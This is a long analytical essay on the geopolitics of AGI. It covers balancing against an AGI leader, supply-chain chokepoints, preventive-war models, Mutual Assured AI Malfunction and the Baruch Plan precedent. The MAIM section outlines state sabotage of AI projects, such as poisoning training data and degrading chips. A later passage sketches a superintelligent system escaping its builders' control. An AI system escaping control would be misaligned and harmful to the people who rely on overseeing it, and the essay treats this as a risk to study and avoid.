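Most countries have no company that can build a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Their governments have four broad choices in dealing with a state that has such a company. They can align with it and accept its terms. They can hedge, as the European Commission did after the June 2026 cut-off, when it drew up its own AI cybersecurity plan but kept negotiating for access to American models. They can balance against the leading state alone, by building up their own AI and armed forces, or they can pool their strength with other states. Many governments combine these choices. South Korea, for instance, belongs to Pax Silica and also pays its own companies to develop large models.

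### Whether anyone would balance

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will arm or form alliances against any state that becomes too strong. Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that they stop doing so once the leader is far enough ahead. A challenger would need years to catch up and would face the leader's hostility long before it succeeded. Every potential challenger to the United States also has strong neighbours in Europe or Asia, who would probably arm against it first. In a later book, reviewed by Stuenkel (2015), Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks claimed that the usual constraints on the leading state's security policy largely stop working beyond a certain concentration of power.

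*Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) reports that the United States accounted for 66% of military spending by seven major powers in 2006. Even an alliance of the other six would have spent only about half as much.

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of computing power, which leaves 28% for everyone else, including China. By that measure alone, the United States might already be past the threshold above which, according to Wohlforth, other states stop balancing against the leader. China still builds its own chips and models, but this does not refute Wohlforth, because Ikenberry and colleagues require the leader to be far ahead in every important kind of capability, and computing power is only one. The Cato Institute, replying to Brooks and Wohlforth, argues that balancing against the United States shows that the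 world is not unipolar. But if any balancing proves that the leader is below the threshold, no evidence could count against Wohlforth's claim.

T. V. Paul (2005) agreed that the major powers had not armed against the United States but thought they were resisting it by other means. He called this soft balancing, in which states form limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the United Nations, to restrain a stronger one. Hard balancing means arms build-ups and military alliances. Paul expects soft balancing when three conditions hold: the leader's behaviour worries other states without seriously threatening their sovereignty, they need public goods that only the leader can supply, and the leader cannot easily retaliate. In *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005), Pape adds economic measures to these methods and warns that soft balancing could lead to hard balancing if the United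 States continued its aggressive policies.

Soft balancing has a mixed record. In 1999 Russia and China denied NATO Security Council approval for its war over Kosovo, but NATO bombed Yugoslavia anyway. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) describes how Latin American states tried from 1898 to 1936 to end US interventions by creating international norms against them. The United States signed a protocol renouncing intervention in 1936, but helped overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954. A campaign that took nearly four decades would be far too slow against an AI lead that widened by itself.

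Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, doubt that much of this behaviour is balancing. They argue that an action counts as balancing only if states would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. They think economic interest, regional security, disputes over particular policies and domestic politics explain the same events better. European AI policy is hard to classify by this test. The EU announced its plan for large AI data centres in 2025, before the June cut-off, and it wanted growth and jobs as well as independence. Christopher Layne calls it "leash-slipping" when states that do not fear an attack by the leader build up their own strength so that they can act independently. That seems to describe Europe's plans better than balancing does.

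If Wohlforth is right, other states will give up their own frontier projects as an AGI power's lead grows, and compete for access to its systems. If Pape and Paul are right, they will also vote against it, buy from other suppliers where they can, and withhold data or bases. Their choice may depend on how frightened they are. In *Waiting for Balancing*, Lieber and Alexander (2005) argue that states did not balance against the United States because its strategy threatened only a few regimes. Paul adds that the major powers had little fear of conquest because several had nuclear weapons, the United States did not need their land, and local resistance made occupation too difficult.

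AGI could weaken nuclear deterrence and make it easier to occupy other countries, so other states might have the most reason to arm when they are least able to catch up. *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro's reply to Wohlforth, disputes the claim that a world with one dominant power is peaceful. There is good reason to share his doubt, because frightened states would have no strong ally to turn to.

### Seven sources of bargaining power

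If the United States were the only AGI power, other countries would still control things it wanted. This table roughly estimates how long US stocks and installed equipment would protect the country if others cut off supply.

| Source | Main holders | How soon a cut-off would hurt the leader | Could AGI help the leader replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, with German suppliers | Months without servicing; a year or more without new machines | Yes, over many years |
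| Advanced chip fabrication | Taiwan | Months | Yes, over several years |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Weeks to months | Yes, within a few years |
| Energy | Gulf states and other hosts of data centres | At once, but only at those sites | Yes, with fuel at home |
| Data | Hospitals, companies and governments everywhere | Years | Probably |
| Markets | The EU, Japan, India | Months to years | Partly |
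| Military bases | Dozens of host countries | Days, in a crisis | Partly |

**Lithography.** ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. According to Negele and colleagues, the laser system alone has 457,329 parts, and Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to develop such machines and failed. But most of ASML's machines are in Asia, so a cutoff would hurt Taiwanese and South Korean factories before any American data centre. ASML also depends on Cymer, its American laser division, so Washington could stop ASML's production too. Europe relies on the United States for defence, cloud computing and energy, and Negele and colleagues call the situation a kind of mutual deterrence. EU member states mainly set their own export controls, so the Dutch might face most of the retaliation for a cutoff that helped all of Europe.

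**Chip fabrication.** If Taiwan's TSMC stopped supplying the United States, existing American data centres would keep running, but if the country had planned to double its computing power in a year, it would end the year with only half of what it planned. Taiwan could hardly risk this, because it relies on American arms and might need American forces against China. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, which would give the United States a start on replacing the rest.

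High-bandwidth memory supplies an AI processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korean companies lead the market. Because the American company Micron also makes it, memory is probably the easiest of these three chokepoints for the United States to replace, although much of Micron's production is in Asia. An AI chip needs lithography, fabrication and memory, so any one of the countries that control them could disrupt production alone. A joint refusal to supply them would do little extra damage, but it would make it harder for the leader to punish one country while rewarding the others.

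**Energy.** American companies have planned data centres in the Middle East because power there is cheap and plentiful. A host government could switch those sites off within minutes, but it would lose the income and probably its own access to the models. The United States also has large supplies of natural gas, so it could eventually run such data centres at home.

**Data.** Developers have already copied much of the public internet, so other states can withhold only private data, such as medical records or factory measurements. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, developers run out of good data and fail to produce an adequate synthetic substitute. Private data would be very valuable then, but in that scenario AI progress also stalls before anyone builds AGI. A state that did have AGI could presumably run its own experiments and collect much of the data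 it needed.

**Markets.** The EU has about 440 million consumers and 17% of world output. American AI companies need foreign sales to recover their costs, and will need them more if training becomes more expensive. Negele and colleagues cite some estimates that a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. They propose that the EU could ask for assured access to frontier models in return for access to its market, much as it made Switzerland accept free movement of people. The EU also benefits from the "Brussels Effect", in which companies apply its rules worldwide because maintaining one version of a product costs less than maintaining several. AGI would weaken both advantages. A company that earned enough by automating the American economy would need European customers less, and AI programmers could maintain regional versions cheaply.

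Paul cites a 2004 count of nearly 650 American military bases worldwide, with basing rights in more than forty countries. The United States can therefore often replace one host with another, though Turkey's refusal in 2003 shows that it cannot always do so in time. Even if autonomous aircraft reduced its need for airfields, countries that host certain radars and satellite ground stations would probably keep some leverage for longer than those that host airfields, because some of these facilities work only in particular places.

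### What an alternative would cost

A 2026 editorial in The Economist called a state-backed project to match the best American models "doomed". OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised well over $100 billion, and the editorial argues that an attempt on a much smaller budget would not be credible. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion, but only €7 billion of this is new public money, less than a tenth of what either company had raised. The rest would have to come mainly from existing programmes and private investors, who would spread it over many companies and uses.

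The Economist is probably right about matching the frontier, but a government could settle for staying somewhat behind it. Chinese developers trail by months with about a seventh of America's computing power, and Negele and colleagues estimated that European companies were six to twelve months behind in 2025. Copying known methods costs less than discovering them. But a government would have to pay for each new generation of models, and the cost would rise if training runs kept growing. It would also need researchers, who are scarce. In 2022, only about 8% of top AI researchers worked in continental Europe and another 8% in Britain.

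Domestic data centres are cheaper insurance. They can run open-weight models if a supplier withdraws its own, and AI companies will pay to use them in the meantime, so The Economist sees no need for subsidies. The EU plans three to five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission has proposed a €20 billion fund for them, or about €4 billion each for five.

Delay may be a bigger obstacle than money. The average wait for a grid connection is three years in Britain and India and three and a half in Germany and South Korea, compared with two in the United States. According to The Economist, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that a nine-month delay hurts a data centre's finances nearly as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill. Negele and colleagues report that approval for a new European data centre takes about 48 months on average.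 A company that applied at the end of 2026 might therefore wait until the end of 2030 for permission, and they estimate that AGI could exist by then.

Middle powers could afford much more together than alone. Raising $100 billion would take roughly 15% of Sweden's annual output but about 0.5% of the EU's. Sharing the cost can also make an alternative supplier worth paying for. Suppose one would save each country 25 units a year but cost 40 units a year to run. No country would gain by building it alone, but four equal partners would each pay 10 and save 25. If they published the model's weights, however, other countries could use it without paying, and each partner would be tempted to leave the cost to the rest.

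European governments have succeeded and failed at such projects before. France and Germany announced Quaero, a rival to Google, in 2005, and Germany left within two years. Airbus, which began in 1970, did overtake Boeing in annual airliner deliveries, but not until 2003. A joint AI project would also have to buy most of its chips from American companies at first. Negele and colleagues recall that a Biden administration rule, since revoked, limited how many advanced chips 18 EU members could buy. A group that included the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could at least offer its own chipmaking supplies in exchange for chips.

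Turning to China would be the cheapest option for a government that mainly wanted models, because the leading Chinese ones are free to download. The government would still need chips, and China has few to spare. Huawei reportedly made about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Chinese companies had imported about a million American ones the year before. The United States might also refuse to sell chips to a country that moved closer to China. China might not be more reliable than the United States, since it has used its rare-earth exports to put pressure on other countries. The Economist expects it to restrict access to its models for strategic reasons too. If China became the single AGI power, its customers would face a similar choice, with American models as the weaker alternative.

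### Advice for Europe and for swing states

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, January 2026) examines South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have enough technology and diplomatic freedom to deal with both the United States and China. Tran identifies three strategies for these states. They can delay commitments while it is unclear which technology or rules will prevail, side with each power on different issues, and act as intermediaries, for example by auditing and certifying AI systems when the great powers do not trust each other's claims. This last role is possible because even full access to a model's weights may not reveal why the model behaves as it does, so governments have to rely on trustworthy procedures.

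This advice suits a world with two competing suppliers. If one state's advantage grew every year, countries that delayed would probably get worse offers. A single AGI power would also have little need for an intermediary, because it would have no equal to negotiate with. Swing states could still certify its systems for nervous customers, but they could not easily make it submit to their tests. Selective alignment would probably last longest, since even a very dependent country might use the leader's AI in its factories and another model in its courts. All three of Tran's countries belong to Pax Silica, so they have already moved some way towards the United States.

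In a report first published in December 2025 and reissued in May 2026, Negele and colleagues say they think Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and marginalisation. They want the president of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report on how Europe could benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, prepare its institutions and help keep the world stable. Their model is Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which took about a year. That delay would be reasonable if AGI arrived in the late 2030s, but harmful if it arrived before 2030. Europe could reduce the risk by speeding up permits and grid connections while the experts write the report, since those steps would be useful under almost any forecast.

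The Economist recommends building data centres, protecting chokepoints and becoming a large customer of American AI companies, which would then have a reason to lobby against restrictions on foreign buyers. It also suggests offering sites for data centres in exchange for the same models that Americans get. These measures should work while the companies need revenue and electricity, but they would work less well against a state that had taken over its leading AI project and could pay for it from a rapidly growing economy.

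Open-weight models would lose some of their insurance value too. If AI research sped up sharply, a model a few months behind the frontier would be much weaker than the newest one. It could still translate documents, since that task would not get harder, but it would be a poor defence against an attacker using the newest model. Developers might also stop publishing weights once their models became powerful enough to threaten the developers' own governments.

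### When bargaining power expires

A state that controls a chokepoint has the most leverage before the leader can do without it. Suppose a cut-off today would do 100 units of damage to the leader, and the leader replaces a fifth of its original dependence each year. The threatened damage falls to 60 units after two years and to zero after five. If the two sides would agree on concessions worth half the threatened damage, the state could get 50 units' worth today but only 30 in two years. If AGI arrived after those two years and doubled the pace of replacement, the leverage would disappear after three and a half years instead of five.

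This happened with Britain's uranium. The American programme was short of ore when Britain made its bargain in January 1948. By October 1957 American production had grown so much that the Atomic Energy Commission announced it no longer wanted to expand production, so Britain would have had far less to offer by then.

Bargaining early also has risks. An open threat gives the leader a reason to replace the supplier sooner, and Negele and colleagues warn that tighter European controls on chipmaking machines could push China to do this. The supplier might also settle for too little if the AGI lead turned out to be brief. It can limit these risks by making its offer privately and by continuing to improve its product so that it stays hard to replace.

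The holder's terms matter as much as its timing. A promise of future access is worth little if the leader can break it once it has its own lithography machines. The holder would gain more from chips in its own data centres, a copy of the weights that its staff can run, or factories and trained engineers at home, because these are harder to withdraw. The leader is most likely to agree to such terms while it still needs the holder's supplies, which may be years before voters in the Netherlands or South Korea believe AGI is coming.

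## How a rival might act before the lead is secure

A chipmaking country whose leverage is about to expire can try to bargain with it early. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to fall behind might instead try to stop the leader's project by force. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, calls this preventive attack. The attacker might fire missiles at data centres, hack the models, sabotage power lines, or threaten or kill researchers. Mueller distinguishes this from pre-emptive attack, in which a state strikes because it thinks the other side is about to. The leader might also attack to protect an existing monopoly. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider both securing AGI's advantages and denying them to a rival as motives for attack.

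### Why the leader's promises may not be enough

War destroys what the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once its position improves. This is called the commitment problem. A state close to AGI could promise to treat its rival generously, but the rival knows that nothing would make the state keep its promise once it was far stronger. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger is greatest when a large shift in power happens quickly.

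In a simple model of this, two states divide something worth 1 each year, such as influence over a region, and the winner of a war would get all of it for good. The declining state would win a war now with probability p and a war next year with probability q. Fighting would do it damage equal to c years' worth of the thing in dispute. It values each year at d times the year before, so having everything for ever is worth 1 + d + d² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − d). Fighting now is therefore worth p/(1 − d) − c.

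If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole benefit, worth 1. From next year it can expect only as much as it could get by fighting then, or nothing if fighting would be worse than nothing. It therefore fights now if

p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, q/(1 − d) − c)

With d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 1, the left side is 4, and the declining state fights if q is below about 0.43. A fall of about seven percentage points in its chance of winning is enough to cause a war, even if the rising state offers it everything for a year.

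With c = 5, as nuclear retaliation might imply, fighting is worth nothing and waiting is worth at least 1, so the declining state does not fight even if q is zero. It never fights once c reaches 4. But raising c from 1 to 3 only lowers the threshold for q from 0.43 to 0.41, because a higher c also weakens the declining state's bargaining position next year.

The speed of the power shift matters as much as the cost of war. With c back at 1, suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50% to zero by five points a year. It never fights, because each year the rising state can offer enough to make up for that year's loss. If the whole fall comes in one year, the declining state fights. A sustained intelligence explosion could shift power that fast, but AI that spread slowly through factories and armies probably would not.

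The model assumes that a war settles everything and that both governments know the odds. It also leaves out limited attacks, which may be more likely.

### Acting on a belief that may be wrong

A government cannot know its future chance of winning a war, so it has to act on an estimate. Mueller concludes that beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI actually is or what it could do. A state might attack because it fears that AI will give its rival the ability to launch a disarming strike, even if no AI could ever do so.

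A government may have reason to attack even if it thinks the danger is unlikely. Suppose it sees a one-in-five chance that a rival's AGI will leave it helpless next year (q = 0), and a four-in-five chance that nothing will change. With the earlier numbers and c = 1, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 4, or 3.88, and fighting is worth 4, so the government would attack. Fighting is the better choice whenever the chance of becoming helpless is above about one in six.

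Mueller therefore advises whichever country is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He admits that the American government has little influence over this compared with companies that attract investors by overselling it. The government has also made bold claims about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the RAND exercises described earlier, participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which suggests that such beliefs affect policy.

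For now, few leaders seem to believe that a decisive moment is near. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and widespread use of AI as no less important than having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, attacking the American project would be counterproductive. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That lowers the risk of preventive war but makes governments careless about losing control of AI.

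Researchers disagree about whether more openness would help. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because governments would form consistent expectations. Openness would calm a rival that had overestimated the leader's progress but alarm one that had underestimated it. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to be especially willing to risk war if it became clear that a rival's AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

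### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, claim that the threat of sabotage can keep any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. A state that raced for a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of its systems, so they would disable the project before it was finished. If every state expects this, none has much reason to race, and superintelligence arrives later.

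*Superintelligence Strategy* presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as both a description of the present and a proposal. In its example, the rival starts by spying on developers' messages and devices. It may then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, which is hard to detect because training runs are unpredictable. The rival then moves to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then to missile or bomb attacks on the same targets, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI.

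A leader could try to protect its project by building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise the project, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence would not stay stable by itself. It recommends that governments make clear in advance how sabotage might escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips from reckless regimes. It also recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Rivals would need enough information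 to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. The standoff is meant to buy time, not to last for decades.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

MAIM requires a state to know what its rival is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy, since at most companies a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. Such a flaw may let a spy read a company's messages, but officials would still have to judge from them whether a model was about to start improving itself, which even its developers might not know. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The CIA expected the first Soviet bomb later than it came, even though that programme needed mines and reactors, and an advance in software leaves fewer traces.

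Even with perfect information, the two sides would need to know which step would provoke an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, so no single one would be an obvious red line. Governments could choose an arbitrary limit, such as a maximum number of chips in one project. But Mueller points out that a precise red line lets an opponent safely come right up to it, and that leaders dislike committing to a fixed response. With more than one rival, the most nervous government sets the limit, because according to Hendrycks and colleagues, a project is in danger if any capable rival finds it unacceptable. Russia might set a stricter limit than China because it has little frontier AI of its own to lose.

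The effects of sabotage depend on the size of the lead. If the leader is four months ahead of a rival and the rival's attack delays it by six, the rival is now two months ahead, and the old leader has the same reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues might accept several rounds of this, since both projects would slow down. The danger is that one side might use missiles to end the exchange.

Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter a rival from attacking the leader's AI project. Mueller and two RAND colleagues have pointed out that a state losing the race would gladly give up its own weaker project to destroy a better one. The leader would therefore have to threaten to escalate, by attacking something the rival values more. It also has to know whom to punish. No one could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a government might well believe it could corrupt a training run without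 being caught.

Better defences do not necessarily deter a cheap attack either. Suppose a cyberattack costs 1 and has a 10% chance of preventing a loss of 50, so its expected benefit to the attacker is 5. If the leader's new security measures halve the attack's chance of success, the expected benefit falls to 2.5. That is still more than the attack costs, so the attacker goes ahead.

The threat of the most severe attacks may be empty. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, while MAIM relies on a permanent threat to do so.

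MAIM is more convincing as a prediction that rivals will use espionage and sabotage than as a system that would keep the peace. States have already used such methods against nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but it slowed Iran's enrichment programme without stopping it. A similar attack on an AI developer could delay it by weeks or months, but would probably not make a government abandon a project it considered vital to its survival.

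### Why racing could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) criticises the case for a US race to superintelligence on that case's own assumptions, which are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might risk war to stop it. They would have to act before the project succeeded, since they could not win afterwards. They might be tempted to launch a limited attack because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

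The United States could escape this danger only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence was worth, if it could hide its own enormous project, or if the rivals thought they could win the race themselves. The argument for racing assumes that the rivals do understand what superintelligence is worth, and secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale. If the rivals' confidence in winning is justified, the United States has a good chance of losing the race.

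Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about losing control, though they take no position on how likely that is. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast. Control is hardest under those conditions, and a race leaves less time for precautions. Even if the project succeeded and the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have unprecedented power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably end liberal democracy.

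Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive can reject this argument, but they also lose the main reason to race. The argument is weaker in assuming that all governments understand the stakes. If the American government believed in a decisive advantage and the Chinese government did not, the United States could race with less danger of attack. Mazarr, and Rendall and colleagues, describe roughly this situation today, though it could change quickly after a visible breakthrough.

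Whether governments would race to build superintelligence depends on what they expect to gain by racing alone. Suppose two states each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the lone racer gets only 2, because it might be attacked or lose control of its system. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and believe it describes the race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does.

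*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse, even though repeated play often helps players cooperate in simpler games. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies the same game to the choice between rushing ahead and managing the dangers together.

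The payoffs in these models are assumptions, so the models cannot show which game the two governments are playing. They do show that a government will race if it believes it would keep control of its AI and escape attack, but might hold back if it seriously doubts either and can tell that its rival is holding back too.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, warn that the United States could lose the race, cause a war, or help cause a loss of human control over AI. They find it hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed state over apparently harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A declining state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might also automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead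 hand" system is a precedent. A false alarm could then start a war that no government had chosen. They do not think China is bent on racing to superintelligence yet, so they want the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking China into a race.

### Being able to survive an attack

Another approach is to make attacks less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to let the United States avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and keep its options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable during the Cold War.

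Mazarr's similar proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better intelligence and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind. The most important part is making society more resilient, which includes spreading out and hardening AI infrastructure and preparing hospitals, power companies and other services to keep working during an attack.

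This directly contradicts MAIM, in which Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable so that nobody dares to seek a monopoly. Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr want them hardened to remove the temptation to attack. Which approach is better depends on what the rival expects the data centres to produce. If it expects only a stronger competitor, hardening leaves it less to gain from an attack. But a rival that expects to be disarmed by a superintelligence would lose its last chance to prevent that, and it may attack before the hardening is finished.

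Some measures avoid this conflict. Mueller recommends better ways of tracing cyberattacks, which make secret sabotage riskier without threatening anyone who isn't planning it. Backup power and spare capacity also do little to frighten a rival. But companies may resist them because they raise costs and slow development, and the American government has limited influence over the private firms that own most of the targets.

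### The phase in which attack is most tempting

Of the four phases in the CNAS report, the most dangerous is probably the one in which one state is on the cusp of AGI, because its rival can see a large shift in power coming and may still be able to prevent it. Earlier, while both states are only pursuing AGI, neither has much reason to fight over it. Once one state has AGI and the other does not, an attack might come too late if AGI is decisive, and might be unnecessary if it isn't. When both have it, the original reason for attacking is gone, although each might still fear the other's next advance. A government that could not tell which phase it was in might attack a project that was years from success.

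CNAS considers the possibility that China will take the lead. It recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to copy or steal the technology if China succeeds first. Stokes even suggests that Washington should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, including before China has AGI.

An exercise is cheap and might persuade officials that such strikes would fail. But the Chinese government can also read the report and learn that some Americans consider AGI worth a war between nuclear powers, which could lead it to hide its projects better or give AGI higher priority. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, which would be harder to use if China believed that the United States was preparing an attack.

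### The preventive war that America did not fight

The United States faced a version of this choice after 1945, when it had the atomic bomb and expected the Soviet Union to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Most of his statements at the time, however, called for the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a "truly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat.

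The idea of preventive war became more popular in some circles after the Soviet test of 1949, when the United States had lost its monopoly but still had far more bombs. In a speech in August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said Americans should be willing to become "aggressors for peace". The White House disowned the speech. A few days later Truman said in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. When Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, boasted to a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week, the air force suspended him.

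The main official argument against preventive war was that it would not work. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, estimated that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The United States had even fewer bombs during its atomic monopoly. In the model's terms, p was low and c was high, especially for the European allies the United States wanted to protect. The shift in power also seemed distant until the Soviet test, and by then it was too late to prevent it.

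NSC-68 also noted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The model leaves out such objections, but they mattered to Truman, who had to keep the support of voters and allies. They seem to have mattered again in 1964, when China was close to its first nuclear test and, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese programme. China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, so attacking it would have been far less dangerous than attacking the Soviet Union. President Johnson's advisers still preferred to let the test happen rather than make an unprovoked attack alone.

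Israel, by contrast, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the reactor was a single exposed target. An AGI project in a small country with one large data centre would be similarly vulnerable. The American and Chinese projects are much safer from open attack, because both countries have nuclear weapons and many data centres.

In 1950, Truman could bomb the Soviet Union or wait. Today, a government that feared a rival's AGI could also sabotage a training run and deny responsibility. It would not need to persuade voters, risk its allies' cities or be sure of success, so the reasons that ruled out war then would deter sabotage much less.

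## Whether an AI treaty is possible with a single leader

In 1946, the Truman administration offered to end the US atomic monopoly by treaty. The talks, which failed, are the closest precedent for a treaty between a single AGI power and everyone else.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven members of the Security Council and Canada. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, worked out an American position for Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the position's ideas.

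The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published that March, questioned whether inspection could work. The same plants can make reactor fuel and explosives, so if countries kept their own plants and promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to guess what the engineers intended. The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Inspectors would then only have to find a national enrichment plant to prove a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs and perhaps a year's warning before that government built its first bomb. The report did not say how to punish a violation.

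Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch addressed the commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but added that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. Acheson thought this would wreck any chance of Soviet agreement and gain nothing, because a great power determined to build bombs would ignore a Council vote, and other countries would then have to respond as best they could.

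The Baruch Plan set no dates for its steps, but their order favoured the United States. Countries would first open their territory to a survey of uranium and thorium, and the Authority would take control of mines and plants. The Americans would stop making bombs, dispose of their existing ones and hand over the last of their knowledge only when the whole system, including penalties, was working.

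Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months after it took effect. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violations by their own citizens. The veto would stay. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories.

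On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor five days earlier. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the talks continued into 1948 without a result.

### Why it failed

Baruch's attack on the veto is the most familiar explanation, but it is almost certainly incomplete. Soviet delegates also objected to foreigners owning mines and running plants on Soviet soil, an arrangement at the core of the milder Acheson–Lilienthal version. In June 1947 they offered periodic inspection of declared plants that would remain in national hands, which Lilienthal's board had thought unsafe.

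The order of the steps was a deeper problem. If the treaty had collapsed halfway under Baruch's plan, the United States would still have had its bombs, while the Soviet Union would have stopped its own work and shown foreigners where its uranium was. Gromyko's plan would have left the Americans exposed instead. Rivals can sometimes avoid this problem by disarming in small matched steps, as Washington and Moscow later did with thousands of warheads. But in mid-1946 the United States had nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so they could not make matching cuts.

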